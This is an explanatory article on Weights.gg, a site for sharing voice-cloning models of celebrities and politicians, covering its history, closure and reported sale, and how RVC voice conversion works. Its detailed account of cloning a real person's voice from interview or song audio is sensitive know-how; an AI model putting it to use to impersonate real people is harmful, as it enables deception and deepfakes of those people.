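# Weights.gg: a sharing site for celebrity voice-cloning models and its closure in 2026

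## What Weights.gg was

Weights.gg was a website where people made, published and used artificial copies of voices. A small San Francisco company ran the site, a free desktop program called Replay, and an iPhone app. Users could train a model on recordings of one voice and share it on the site, or use someone else's model to produce a song or spoken clip. The top voices included Taylor Swift, Kanye West and members of the K-pop group Blackpink, and the library also held Donald Trump and Joe Biden, according to DT Next's *OpenAI snaps up firm that makes tools to clone people's voice*. The company announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down, and the service ended on April 1. In May, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had bought the company's intellectual property and hired its staff.

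### Voice models, voice conversion and AI covers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is good enough. The site took its name from them. A voice model is a file of weights tuned to one particular voice. A program has to load the file and feed it sound, but anyone who has the file can copy it, post it or send it to a friend, which makes a sharing site for voices possible.

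People mainly used these files for voice conversion, which *An RFP dataset for Real, Fake, and Partially fake audio detection* (2024) defines as altering a recording of one speaker so that it sounds like another while the words stay the same. For example, when a user sings a verse into a microphone and picks a Taylor Swift model, the program keeps the words, melody, timing and any odd phrasing, but makes the voice sound like Swift's.

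Text-to-speech starts from typed text instead, so the software has to make up the whole delivery, including where to pause, which word to stress, and how high to pitch it. This is often what people want for speech, but it is less useful for a song because typed lyrics, unlike sung ones, don't include the tune.

An AI cover is voice conversion applied to an existing song. The maker first needs the vocals alone, either from an unaccompanied version or by using software to separate them from the instruments in the finished track. The maker then runs the vocals through the voice model and lays the result over the original backing. *Avoiding an AI-imposed Taylor's Version of all music history* (2024) describes the separation step and names SoftVC VITS and RVC as the main tools for replacing the voice. RVC, short for Retrieval-based Voice Conversion, is open-source software. AI Directory, a catalogue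 of AI tools, describes Weights.gg as a community hub for RVC models.

People were sharing RVC models of celebrities before the first firmly dated trace of the company. For *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* (2023), researchers wanted fake speech in the voices of eight public figures and found ready-made models of them all. The eight were Biden, Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Swift, the actors Ryan Gosling and Margot Robbie, and Linus Sebastian. The researchers searched AI Hub, a server on the chat service Discord where hobbyists kept track of such files, and downloaded the models from Hugging Face, a general repository for AI software. In 2023 a newcomer had to find a chat server, fetch a file from a site built for developers and then get an open-source program running. Weights.gg made an existing practice more convenient by offering the library and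 the software under one name.

### The site, the desktop program and the phone app

People used the website to post what they had made and browse what others had posted. Both DT Next and The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* compare it to a social network.

Replay was free and processed audio on the user's own Windows or macOS computer. According to the technology site KOCPC, users imported a song or pasted the address of a YouTube video, chose a voice and clicked a button. The program could also remove the vocals from a track for karaoke. MuseHub's *Replay*, the program's page in an online store for music software, also lists blending several voices in one track, shifting the pitch to suit the new singer, converting speech as well as song, and training a new voice model on the computer's own graphics chip.

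The phone app was for people who didn't have such a chip or didn't want to use desktop software. *Weights*, its entry in the app catalogue Spark by MWM, advertises voice cloning "without needing a powerful PC or technical skills". Users could import audio from YouTube, record themselves or type text.

Weights.gg was marketed to content creators, musicians and fans of remixes in its MuseHub listing, and the app's catalogue entry mentions TikTok and covers sung by "any character". Some of the known uses match this marketing. DT Next mentions a YouTube user who showed how to clone the actor Samuel L. Jackson's voice with the company's technology, and other people made voices of Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck. Nobody has published what share of users cloned celebrities and what share cloned themselves or a voice they had invented.

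The number of users is also uncertain. The app's own advertising description invited people to join "millions of members", and FundBat's *JonLuca DeCaro*, an entry in a startup directory, gives a figure of 5 million creators without evidence. Spark by MWM credits the iPhone app with more than 275,000 downloads and 900 ratings. Another app tracker, AppGoblin's *Weights*, shows 757 ratings, presumably from a slightly earlier date. These figures can all be true, because the website and Replay had users who never used the phone app, and a member may just be someone who once opened an account. The more reliable figures, from the app trackers, suggest only that hundreds of thousands of people tried the phone app.

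### Staff, money and founders

Little of what is known about Weights.gg comes from the company. The account of its sale comes from the New York Times report, which relied on two people who knew about the deal and spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss it. DT Next ran a long version with those details, and other outlets then summarised the Times. Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg* mentions a six-person team, The Decoder about six employees and DT Next a half-dozen, but these figures all come from the Times and so don't corroborate one another. The rest of the record consists of app listings, the notice on the company's website (as journalists described it) and a few directory entries of uneven quality.

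Biometric Update reports that Weights.gg was based in San Francisco. DT Next reports that it raised roughly $4 million in venture capital, citing PitchBook, a research firm that compiles data on private companies. None of the coverage names an investor, dates a funding round or gives a valuation.

JonLuca DeCaro writes of being "the co-founder of Weights" in *About*, the introductory page of a personal blog. DeCaro is a software engineer who grew up in north-east Italy, moved to the United States in 2014 to study in Los Angeles, and worked at Citadel, Pinterest, Google and Apple before founding a company called Alta. Another copy of the page, at a different address, is almost the same but names Alta Labs instead of Weights. It is probably older, though neither copy is dated. The blog doesn't explain what Weights makes. FundBat explicitly links DeCaro's company to voice cloning and lists the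 same former employers, a match good enough to accept that this is the right Weights. FundBat is also the only source that calls DeCaro the chief executive. The term "co-founder" implies at least one other founder, but the available sources do not name one.

The iPhone app's listed publisher is Paulson Court Inc. This may have been the legal name of the company behind Weights.gg, or a separate entity that held the developer account. Press reports refer to the company only as Weights.gg, and no corporate registration has been found that would show which is correct.

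### From launch to closure

It is unclear exactly when Weights.gg opened. According to FundBat, DeCaro co-founded the company in 2023, while AI Directory lists the site as launching "around 2024". These dates could both be right if the founders spent some months building the site before opening it, but neither source is reliable.

The first firm date is April 14, 2024, when the iPhone app came out; AppGoblin also lists April 2024. Replay reached MuseHub the same year, and its first release there was version 4.4.2. Software does not usually start at version four, so Replay had very likely been available on the company's own site for a while, though how long is unclear.

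The company also began to use the address weights.com, though it is unclear when. The app listing recorded by AppGoblin, last updated in the store on December 12, 2025, links to that address for the terms of use and privacy policy. Journalists were still using the name "Weights.gg" in May 2026.

Weights.gg announced its closure in March 2026. According to a website message described in Techstrong AI's *OpenAI Quietly Acquires Voice Cloning Startup Weights.gg Amid Rising Synthetic Media Controversies*, all services and content stopped on April 1. The Decoder gives the same date for the company's farewell to its community. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable* dates the New York Times report to Friday, May 15. The sale has no public date beyond "earlier this year", so it is unclear whether OpenAI had already agreed to buy the company when Weights.gg announced the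 closure.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DeCaro co-founds the company (unconfirmed) | FundBat |
| Around 2024 | The website launches (unconfirmed) | AI Directory |
| April 14, 2024 | The iPhone app comes out | Spark by MWM |
| 2024 | Replay appears on MuseHub as version 4.4.2 | MuseHub |
| December 12, 2025 | Latest recorded update of the iPhone app; its listing links to weights.com | AppGoblin |
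| March 2026 | The company announces that it will close | DT Next |
| April 1, 2026 | The company says goodbye to its users and the service ends | The Decoder |
| May 15, 2026 | The New York Times reports the sale to OpenAI | PYMNTS |

### Not Weights & Biases

A search for the sale of "Weights" is likely to turn up a different company, Weights & Biases, which makes a tool that engineers use to keep track of their experiments in training and testing AI models. Its customers are large companies and research teams. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy Weights & Biases in March 2025 and completed the purchase that May for a reported price of about $1.7 billion, according to AI Directory. Weights.gg was not part of that deal. The names are similar because both companies took them from neural networks, in which weights and biases are the two kinds of number that training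 adjusts.

The mix-up also appears in the product's own store listing. MuseHub's description of Replay invites users to choose a voice from "a vast library on Weights & Biases", which is a logging tool for engineers and was never a place to find singing voices. The writer evidently used the better-known company's name by mistake. The developer's page in the same store, MuseHub's *Weights*, has the right name.

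## How a voice model is trained and how it changes one voice into another

Weights.gg was a hub for RVC models, so how good a clone sounded and how much work it took to make depended mostly on the RVC program. The code's public repository dates to March 27, 2023, according to *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' directory of open-source software. The code's MIT licence lets anyone reuse it, even in a commercial product.

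To replace a voice but keep the words and melody, RVC has to separate the voice from the rest of the performance. It trains only on recordings of the target, for example Taylor Swift. It reduces each recording to a description of the words and notes, and a neural network learns to rebuild Swift's sound from that description. To convert someone else's singing, RVC gives the network a description of that person's performance instead. Because the network has only learned to produce Swift's voice, the result is her voice singing what the other person sang. The conversion works better when the description contains less information about who was singing.

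Most entries to the international contest described in *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023) had the same basic design, according to that paper. RVC packaged methods that speech researchers already used so that hobbyists could run them.

### From a finished song to a clean vocal

RVC comes with models from a program called UVR5 that separate vocals from instruments, according to Arasaka ltd.'s *How to train an RVC model?* (2024). These neural networks were trained on songs whose vocals and instruments exist as separate recordings. They estimate how much of the sound is voice at each moment and in each frequency band. They sometimes leave a cymbal or an echo in the vocal, and all the later steps process it as if the singer had made it.

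RVC then processes the vocal at 16,000 samples a second. It filters out rumble below about 48 hertz (Hz, vibrations per second), which is lower than almost anyone sings. It splits long recordings at quiet moments, so that the cuts rarely fall in the middle of a word, and joins the pieces again at the end.

### Describing the words

A network called HuBERT produces the description of what the performer sings. Liu (2024), in *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, explains that HuBERT learned by predicting missing parts of speech recordings, without needing transcripts. To predict a missing sound from those around it, the network had to learn which sounds occur in speech and how they follow one another, and those patterns are much the same across speakers.

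HuBERT produces a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for every fiftieth of a second of audio. RVC's first version used lists of 256 numbers, and its second uses lists of 768. usvc, which distributes pretrained files for several voice programs, labels the second version's features as ContentVec, a later model related to HuBERT and trained to remove more of the speaker's identity. RVC's own documentation uses the name HuBERT.

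Two people who sing the same "ah" produce similar feature vectors, but a trace of each person remains. As a result, the clone sounds partly like the performer. Liu calls this timbre leakage, timbre being the quality that lets a listener tell two voices apart on the same note. Stricter filtering of the features removes more of the performer, but Liu notes that it also removes details of the speech, making the words harder to understand. RVC's retrieval step, described below, is one attempt to deal with leakage.

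### Following and shifting the pitch

The features aren't a reliable record of the melody, so RVC measures pitch separately, 100 times a second. It measures the fundamental frequency (f0), which is how many times a second the singer's vocal folds open and close. Of the six methods the program offers for this, Arasaka ltd. lists one, RMVPE, as a remedy for muted sound. RMVPE is designed to find a singer's pitch even while instruments are playing, which helps when the separation step has left some music behind.

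If the performer's voice is much lower or higher than the target's, the user can shift the pitch by n semitones, a semitone being the distance from one piano key to the next:

f0′ = f0 · 2^(n/12)

Raising a note by an octave, or 12 semitones, doubles its frequency, so a note at 110 Hz becomes 220 Hz. In tests on singing, Liu raised the pitch by 12 semitones to turn a man's voice into a woman's and lowered it by 12 for the reverse. Whole octaves are convenient for AI covers because the new vocal still fits the original backing. After a shift of five semitones, the vocal would clash with the instruments unless the user shifted them by the same amount.

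RVC passes on the shifted pitch both as an exact frequency and as a whole number from 1 to 255. The whole numbers are steps on a scale from 50 to 1,100 Hz, spaced roughly as people hear differences in pitch. In the example, the shift moves the note from step 23 to step 60. Every note above 1,100 Hz, about two octaves above middle C, gets step 255, so part of the network can't distinguish between these notes. RVC assigns only one pitch to each moment, so if two people sing in harmony on the same vocal track, it has to follow one of them or jump between them.

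### Borrowing from the target's own recordings

The "retrieval" in RVC's name refers to a search through features that the program saved during training. For each moment of the performance, RVC finds the most similar saved moments of the target's speech or singing and moves the performer's features towards them. A performer's "ah" becomes more like an "ah" the target sang, which removes some of the performer's own timbre that had leaked into the features.

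Ten minutes of training audio yields about 30,000 saved vectors, and comparing each new vector with all of them would be slow. *faiss tuning TIPS*, the project's guide to this step, describes how a search library called Faiss sorts the saved vectors into clusters in advance, then compares each new vector only with those in the nearest cluster or clusters. This can miss the best match, but the guide suggests that RVC doesn't need much accuracy and that searching a single cluster is enough.

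The search returns eight neighbours, and RVC averages them, giving closer ones more weight. A neighbour with twice the distance score of another gets a quarter of the weight. Arasaka ltd. describes the feature as "top1 retrieval", meaning that the program takes only the best match. The code still contains that older rule as an inactive line above the one that averages eight.

The user decides how far to move the features by setting the index rate, a number a between 0 and 1:

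f′ = a·r + (1 − a)·f

Here f is one number in the performer's feature vector, r is the weighted mean of the same number in the neighbours, and f′ is what the program passes on. Suppose f = 0.40 and, for simplicity, there are only two neighbours, with values of 0.60 and 0.80 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. (The weights depend on distance across the whole vector, so this one number doesn't determine them.) Then r = 0.75 · 0.60 + 0.25 · 0.80 = 0.65. With an index rate of 0.6, f′ = 0.6 · 0.65 + 0.4 · 0.40 = 0.55. The program does the same for the other 767 numbers, 50 times for every second of the song.

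With an index rate of 0 the retrieval has no effect, and with a rate of 1 the retrieved features completely replace the performer's. Those features can fit the words badly, especially if the target never said anything similar in the training audio. *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space* (2026) compared several speech converters, including some that swap features for their nearest neighbours in the target's recordings. Two of these scored highest on similarity to the target, but their speech was much less intelligible and had lower estimated quality. They aren't RVC, and they use a different network to extract features, but their results show the risk of setting a very high index rate.

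Breaths and consonants such as "s" and "t", which have no pitch, cause particular trouble. A poor match can turn them into a lisp or a burst of noise. A setting called "protect" restores some of the performer's own features wherever the program finds no pitch. At a value of 0.33, the performer's unblended features make up about two thirds of the mix at those moments.

### Producing the new vocal

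RVC then turns the features and pitch into sound. In *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, Fischbach, Karimi and colleagues (2025) identify VITS as RVC's main component. VITS was originally a text-to-speech system, and RVC gives it features and pitch instead of text.

An encoder first predicts, for each moment, a range of plausible values for a compressed description of the target's sound. The program picks values at random within that range, so two conversions of the same vocal differ very slightly. A chain of reversible calculations, called a normalising flow, then turns these values into a more detailed description of the target's voice. Finally, a decoder converts the description into a waveform with 32,000, 40,000 or 48,000 samples a second, depending on the model.

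The decoder is a HiFi-GAN. For singing, RVC uses a version that also receives an artificial tone at the exact f0, so the decoder shapes a sound that is already in tune instead of creating the pitch itself. HiFi-GAN was a popular choice at the time. In the 2023 contest, Huang and colleagues counted eight teams using the original and five using the version that adds a tone.

RVC can also adjust the new vocal's loudness to follow the original's, comparing the two every half second. The user then mixes the new vocal with the backing track.

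### Training a voice

RVC's FAQ recommends 10 to 50 minutes of audio, and Arasaka ltd. repeats a recommendation of at least 10 minutes of speech with little noise. The project's repository advertises a good model from 10 minutes or less, but 10 minutes is closer to a minimum than to a typical amount.

According to RVC's training guide, the user names the project, decides whether the model should take pitch into account, and points the program to a folder of recordings. A model without pitch is lighter but unsuitable for singing. The program then prepares the audio, works out its features and pitch, and saves them before training begins.

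Ten minutes of audio is far too little to teach a network with random weights to produce anything like a human voice, so RVC starts from a base network that the project has already trained. The training data was nearly 50 hours of VCTK, an open collection of English speech from many speakers. The base network can already turn features and pitch into speech, and the user's recordings only have to adapt it to one voice. However, VCTK contains no songs, so the network has to learn most of what it knows about high, low and long notes from the user's audio.

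Training adjusts the weights to reduce several penalties, known as losses. One loss compares the network's output with the real recording, using a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. During training, another encoder also extracts the compressed description in the middle of the network directly from the real recording. A second loss increases when the range the network predicted from features and pitch alone doesn't match that description. The network must rely on this prediction during conversion because Swift never sang the performer's version of the line, so there is no real recording to use.

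The remaining losses come from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish real recordings from generated ones. The first network, the generator, has a lower loss when the discriminator classifies its output as real and when real and generated sound produce similar activity inside the discriminator. Comparing this activity gives the generator more detailed feedback than the classification alone. Without a discriminator, networks of this kind tend to produce muffled sound, because a blurred average can still give a fairly low loss when the loss only measures the difference from a recording.

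None of these losses measures whether the clone sounds like the target when somebody else performs, because during training the network only reconstructs the target's own recordings. Liu identifies this gap between training and actual use as a general weakness of voice conversion. It is one reason a model can have excellent training figures but sound disappointing in a song.

It also means that more training can make a model worse. A network trained for too long gets better at copying its training recordings but worse at singing anything else. One pass through all the recordings is called an epoch. RVC's FAQ recommends 20 to 30 epochs for noisy audio, since more won't improve the quality, and lists 200 as acceptable for clean audio.

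### What the two files contain

Training produces a pair of files. The .pth file holds the generator's weights and settings such as the sample rate. The base generators in lj1995's *VoiceConversionWebUI*, the project's store of pretrained files, are 73 to 75 megabytes each, and a finished model has a similar structure. The discriminators there are 143 megabytes each, but conversion doesn't need them, so people who share a voice leave them out. A model of Swift and a model of Donald Trump differ only in the values of their weights.

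The .index file holds the features for the retrieval step, and its size depends on the amount of audio. Ten minutes of audio gives about 30,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. At four bytes per number, they take up roughly 92 megabytes, more than the model itself. If there are more than 200,000 vectors, which takes a little over an hour of audio, the program tries to reduce them to 10,000 typical ones.

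RVC can run without the .index file by skipping the retrieval step, so someone who downloads only the .pth file still gets a working voice, though it probably sounds more like the performer. Neither file contains the recordings as playable audio, but the index is a fairly direct, moment-by-moment record of them.

### Where conversions go wrong

The losses train the network to reproduce everything in the recordings, including a fridge's hum or a bathroom's echo. AI Hub's *Datasets*, a guide from the hobbyist community, therefore advises people who record themselves to unplug the fridge, close the windows and use a small or medium-sized room full of soft things such as beds and pillows. People who clone a celebrity can't control the recording conditions, so they have to use interviews, or vocals that a separation program has extracted from finished songs with the echo still in them.

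The same guide advises recording both low and high notes. A network trained only on a calm speaking voice has no examples of that person singing high notes, so it has to extrapolate, and the result may be thin, hoarse or less like the target. A user can lower the pitch to bring the song back into range, but then either the vocal is in a lower octave or the backing track has to be lowered too.

RVC preserves accent and phrasing by design. Fischbach and colleagues measured this on recordings of people who translated 40 German sentences into their local dialects. They used RVC's second version to convert the recordings into the voice of one middle-aged speaker. The average pitch hardly changed, from 118.7 to 118.3 Hz, and its rise and fall within sentences stayed almost the same. The conversion did change the formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, which contribute a lot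 to how a voice sounds. The lowest formant rose from an average of 536 to 624 Hz.

The researchers also used the converted recordings to train a program that recognises 20 dialects. Adding the converted copies to the originals raised its score for middle-aged speakers from 0.348 to 0.376 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and raised it by about as much for young and old speakers. If conversion had erased the dialects, the copies would probably have been useless or harmful. The experiment doesn't show that the dialects survived completely, since the researchers tested the program on unconverted speech, but it is consistent with the pitch measurements. A Texan who uses a model of a Londoner takes on the Londoner's timbre but keeps their own vowels, unless they can do the accent.

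A good clone of a singer therefore needs a performer who can do a good impression of them. RVC copies the performer's timing, slides and vibrato (the regular wobble on a long note), and a flat note stays flat. It can't add the habits that make the singer recognisable if the performer leaves them out.

### How close the copies get

A fair way to judge a clone is to play it to people who don't know which recordings are real. Huang and colleagues tested 24 entries and two reference systems this way in the 2023 contest. Listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5, then compared a converted phrase with a real one and rated on a four-point scale whether the same person had sung both. The main results come from 40 English-speaking listeners, who gave each system 120 ratings.

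The test found no significant difference in naturalness between the best systems and real singing, but none of those systems matched the target singer's identity as well as real recordings did. A later summary in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put the top system's similarity at 65%, compared with 80% for real recordings of the target. Real recordings fell short of 100% because the same singer can sound like a different person from one phrase to the next.

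RVC was not one of the named systems, and it was only a month old when the teams submitted their results. But several entries combined the same components. For each of two targets, the teams had about 12 minutes of singing to train on, close to what a hobbyist would use. For two other targets, they had four to seven minutes of speech and no singing. Only eight teams scored above 3 for naturalness on this second task, compared with 14 on the first. Huang and colleagues expected this drop because speech covers a narrower range of pitch and doesn't reveal how a person sings. The shorter recordings may also have contributed.

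The 2025 contest covered 33 systems, counting the real recordings and the organisers' own entries, and each received 480 ratings. Five did about as well as real recordings on singer identity, but this does not show that the identity problem is solved, because the task had changed. Teams had to convert a singer's voice into another style of singing, such as falsetto, while keeping the singer's identity the same. A system could therefore score well on identity by preserving the original voice, whereas an AI cover has to replace it. Listeners also heard three real samples this time instead of one, which Violeta and colleagues think helped the scores.

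Listeners found the intended style in about 70% of the best system's output and in about 90% of real recordings. Breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato were the hardest to produce, and Violeta and colleagues suspect this is because these techniques change constantly within a note. RVC avoids part of this problem by copying the performer's pitch, but the performer still has to supply the vibrato and slides.

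Liu tested RVC against Seed-VC, a rival system that needs only one clip of the target voice. For each of four voices, Liu trained a separate model with RVC's second version and gave Seed-VC a single utterance. Both systems then converted Chinese singing, and software did all the scoring.

| Measure | RVC, one trained model per voice | Seed-VC, one clip per voice |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target (higher is better) | 0.726 | 0.741 |
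| Wrong characters in the recognised lyrics | 28.5% | 19.7% |
| Match with the original melody (1 is perfect) | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| Predicted overall sound quality (higher is better) | 3.12 | 3.06 |

Seed-VC and RVC perform almost equally well, except that Seed-VC's lyrics are clearer. That is a striking result for a system given a single utterance, but the comparison isn't ideal for RVC. The four voices came from a collection of speech, so RVC's models weren't trained on any singing, and their base network was trained on English. Liu, who also designed Seed-VC, doesn't report how much audio each model received.

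Automatic scores are not fully reliable. The similarity score comes from software made to verify speakers, and it can be high for speech that people would find unpleasant or unclear, as happened with the nearest-neighbour converters. Violeta and colleagues found that even the best automatic measures only partly matched listeners' judgements, with correlations of up to about 0.8.

### Cloning from a few seconds of audio

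Short-clip cloning, used by Seed-VC, doesn't need a separate model for each voice. One large network is trained in advance on many speakers, using about 101,000 hours of speech for Seed-VC. The user then supplies a clip of the target, which the network treats as the start of a recording to continue in the same voice, without any change to its weights. In Liu's test on speech, similarity fell from 0.868 to 0.795 when the network received only a brief numerical summary of the voice instead of the clip, so the details in the clip matter. Liu traces the approach to text-to-speech and cites F5-TTS, a 2024 model, as one of several that use it.

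For ordinary speech, this has removed most of the reason to train a model. *How many voice samples should I upload for Instant Voice Cloning?*, a help page from the synthetic speech company ElevenLabs, says that 30 seconds of audio can give excellent results. It says that using more than two or three minutes brings little improvement and can make the voice less stable. ElevenLabs is describing its own product, but it has no obvious reason to invent advice to upload less.

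Quality still varies widely between systems. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for short-clip speech cloning unrelated to the RVC program, includes results for French. The two best systems in French, Fish Audio S2 and Higgs TTS 3, scored 0.46 and 0.47 for similarity, and speech-recognition software got about one word in four wrong. StyleTTS2, an older system, scored 0.11, and the software got 70% of the words wrong. By comparison, *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space* gives a score of about 0.7 for two real recordings of the same person. The two papers may have used different scoring software, so the gap is only a rough indication that even good systems fall short of a real voice in some languages.

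Singing is harder, and listeners rated Seed-VC's sung conversions much lower than software did. *R2-SVC* (2025) had people rate them, apparently on the usual scale from 1 to 5. For similarity to the target voice, Seed-VC scored 1.90 on normal songs and 1.21 on difficult ones, while the automatic similarity score rose slightly, from 71% to 72%. The test comes from the developers of a competing system and didn't include RVC, so it can't prove that a trained model would have done better.

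There is still good reason to expect a trained model to help with singing. A ten-second clip can't contain a singer's low notes, high notes, whisper and full voice, so the network has to fill in whatever is missing. Twenty minutes of varied singing can cover most of that range, and the retrieval step can draw on those examples directly. A trained model is also small enough to run on a home computer, and the person who made it can correct it by adding better recordings. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether training helps with singing by having listeners compare RVC, trained on plenty of singing, with a recent short-clip system on the same singers.

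The two methods also differ in what people need to share. With RVC, somebody has to collect and clean the recordings and train the model, but others can then download the model instead of repeating that work. A user of short-clip cloning who wants a celebrity's voice needs only a clip from an interview.

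## How users made, shared and used voices on the site

In 2023 and early 2024, people who trained RVC models at home also had to handle the sharing themselves. AI Hub's *What's RVC* (2024) recommends an Nvidia graphics card for training, or a remote computer for people who don't have one, and lists 5 to 9 gigabytes of storage just to run finished models. According to FDG's *Posting Models to AI Hub*, makers needed a Hugging Face account, audio demos and a server rank of at least level 1 to post a voice on AI Hub's Discord server. They also had to pack the .pth and .index files into a zip archive, because other archive formats didn't work.

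Weights.gg took over most of these tasks. The site was open by October 20, 2023, the date in the file names of the screenshots in AI Search's *Where To Find AI Voice Models for Free*, so AI Directory's launch date of "around 2024" is slightly late. The phone app came out almost six months after the date on the screenshots.

### From a recording to a published voice

To make a voice model, of a favourite singer for example, a user opened an account and uploaded recordings or pasted the address of a YouTube video. The site then trained the model on remote servers. AudioCleaner AI, a rival service, described this process shortly before Weights.gg closed, hoping to attract the site's users. *Weights.gg*, an entry in the AI tools directory Moge, describes the same process.

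The YouTube option let users paste in a video instead of supplying a recording, and a celebrity's interview was as easy to use as a video of themselves.

The finished voice appeared in the library with a name and a picture. Spark by MWM describes one of the phone app's promotional screenshots, which shows a page for a male singer's voice with buttons to play and share it.

Weights.gg kept its own copies of at least some models. A maker called Voxelcraft accidentally deleted a collection of voices on Hugging Face, then left a note there saying people could still use and download the old ones on Weights.gg. Voxelcraft also posted models to AI Hub and another community, AI Hispano. Having copies in several places gave the maker a free backup and meant that deleting a voice in one place did not remove it from the others.

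### Finding a voice and putting it to use

When AI Search published its guide in October 2023, AI Hub's Discord server had just shut down over copyright, and people were asking where to find voices. (A community of the same name was publishing guides again by March 2024.) AI Search compared four alternatives by looking for "gura", presumably the virtual streamer Gawr Gura:

- Hugging Face mixed voices with image generators, so users had to add "rvc" to the search.
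- A site called Voice Models had a tidier list, but it only linked to files stored elsewhere.
- A public spreadsheet showed the number of downloads and alternative links, but searching it required setting up a filter.
- Weights.gg showed a picture of each voice with its likes and comments.

The pictures helped users tell apart singers with the same name. The likes and comments helped them choose between several models of one person without trying them all. A comment from someone who has used a model is more informative than its technical details, which are a poor guide to quality. For example, the eight celebrity models that researchers downloaded for *Real-time Detection of AI-Generated Speech for DeepFake Voice Conversion* had been trained for 300 to 600 epochs, but a higher number doesn't mean a better voice, since too much training can make a model worse.

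AI Search's only complaint was that users had to sign up before downloading a model. They could then run the file in RVC or any compatible program without further involvement from the site.

AI Search also thought that the four alternatives had most or all of the voices from the closed server. If so, much of the site's early catalogue consisted of copies of models that hobbyists had trained elsewhere.

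Most people probably used the voices without downloading anything. In the phone app, they supplied some audio and chose a voice. They could also type text, but an RVC model can only convert existing audio. The app offered what Spark by MWM calls base voices, with names such as Anna, James, Vlad, Eva and Paul. One of these probably read the text aloud, and the chosen model then converted the recording. If so, a typed speech that used Paul as the base voice and a Donald Trump model would have had Trump's timbre but Paul's pauses and emphasis. AudioCleaner AI, which was selling a competing product, calls the site's text-to-speech "limited".

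The phone app also had a feed where people could discover, remix and share each other's creations, so a listener who liked a cover could find the voice behind it and use it on another song without knowing what RVC was.

### The website, the phone app and Replay

The website relied on the company's servers, while Replay relied on the user's own computer. It is safe to infer that the phone app also relied on the servers, because it was so small. Spark by MWM lists the app at 80.7 megabytes, only slightly more than a single RVC voice model, while Replay had to download several gigabytes of files to do the same job.

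In *Replay uses AI to cover your favorite songs, separate vocals and instrumentals*, Rocky (2024) described trying the program in January 2024. Its AI files needed 5 to 6 gigabytes of disk space, and Rocky advised leaving 10 free. Replay required at least 8 gigabytes of memory, but computers with less than 16 sometimes crashed. Processing a song by the Taiwanese band Mayday took less than a minute on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 3080, a powerful gaming graphics card. Replay also worked without a graphics card, but much more slowly.

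| | Website | Phone app | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user needed | A browser and an account | An iPhone | A Windows or macOS computer with at least 8 GB of memory and about 10 GB of free space |
| How audio got in | Uploads or YouTube links | YouTube links, recordings or typed text | Files, recordings or YouTube links |
| Where the conversion ran | Remote servers | Remote servers (inferred) | The user's computer |
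| Where the voice model was | Remote servers, with a download option | Remote servers (inferred) | The user's computer, after a download |

BlipCut, a video software vendor, says Replay also supported Linux. MuseHub and Rocky list only Windows and macOS, so a Linux version may have been available only from the company itself.

Replay came with a list of singers and of cartoon and anime characters, but users had to download most of the voice models by clicking an icon next to the name. A later version could also train a new voice on the computer's own graphics chip, so the recordings and the finished model could both stay on the user's computer.

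Working locally didn't always keep the results private. The version that Rocky tried had a button for creating a link to share a finished cover but none for saving it, and a shared link requires a copy online. The company later changed this for at least some kinds of audio. A guide by the software company Wondershare explains how to find a song made with Replay in a folder on the user's computer.

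### Free trainings, rankings and paid plans

Training takes far more computing time than conversion because the program has to go through the same recordings dozens or hundreds of times. A site that pays for both has good reason to limit training. According to an undated directory entry on AI Search, users got one free training a week and could unlock unlimited free trainings by referring friends. The entry doesn't include the number of referrals required.

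After training their one voice for the week, users could still use other people's models, so the limit encouraged them to choose voices already in the library. It also made training another Taylor Swift voice wasteful if a popular one existed. The allowance gave people a reason to return every week, and someone who never missed a week could add 52 voices a year. Makers who wanted more had to recruit new members, who each got a weekly training too.

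Status was another incentive. According to AI Search, the site ranked users by their contributions and popularity and displayed the top users. Makers could rise in the ranking by adding voices, but they also needed other people to like those voices, which rewarded models of performers with large followings. This may help explain why well-known singers were so prominent, although they would have been popular on any site for making covers.

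AI Search also mentions a Weights bot that people could add to other platforms. It was probably for Discord, where many of the hobbyists already were. Such a bot lets members of a chat server use a service by typing a command, so one person who installs it can introduce everyone else there to the library.

THEJO AI's *Weights GG* mentions another incentive, daily streaks, which reward people for using a service several days in a row. This is weak evidence because most entries in the directory are machine-written, with little or no human checking. The entry does report a specific complaint, that users found the streaks motivating and missed them after an update removed them.

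The site also had paid plans. AudioCleaner AI and Moge's *Weights.gg* both say that subscribers got unlimited training and faster processing, so people could buy what others earned through referrals. Neither gives a price. Moge says free users were limited in both what they could create and how much they could train, but gives no numbers. PromptLoop's *What Does Weights Do?* describes all the tools as free, which was true only within these limits. According to AppGoblin, the phone app had in-app purchases, while Replay was free. AudioCleaner AI says the company never made a profit.

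It is unclear whether training remained available to everyone until the site closed. THEJO AI's entry, online by November 2025, says that recent updates had removed duets and the creation of custom models, and had made downloading separate audio files less flexible. But in March 2026, Spark by MWM was still advertising custom voice models and AudioCleaner AI described training as a current feature. The complaints may have come from users of the phone app, where an update could have removed training without affecting the website. The advertising may also have been out of date.

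### Whose voices were in the catalogue

The press named musicians, actors, politicians and cartoon characters, including Swift, Samuel L. Jackson, Trump and Bugs Bunny. These names all come from the New York Times report, which DigitalToday and Biometric Update summarised. Journalists naturally pick the most recognisable names, so this list is a poor sample of the whole library.

The anime characters in Replay and the search for Gura point to a large group of fans with other interests. Moge suggests that game developers could train voices for minor characters, and PromptLoop describes people uploading their own data to make models for their projects. Neither directory gives an example of anyone doing these things.

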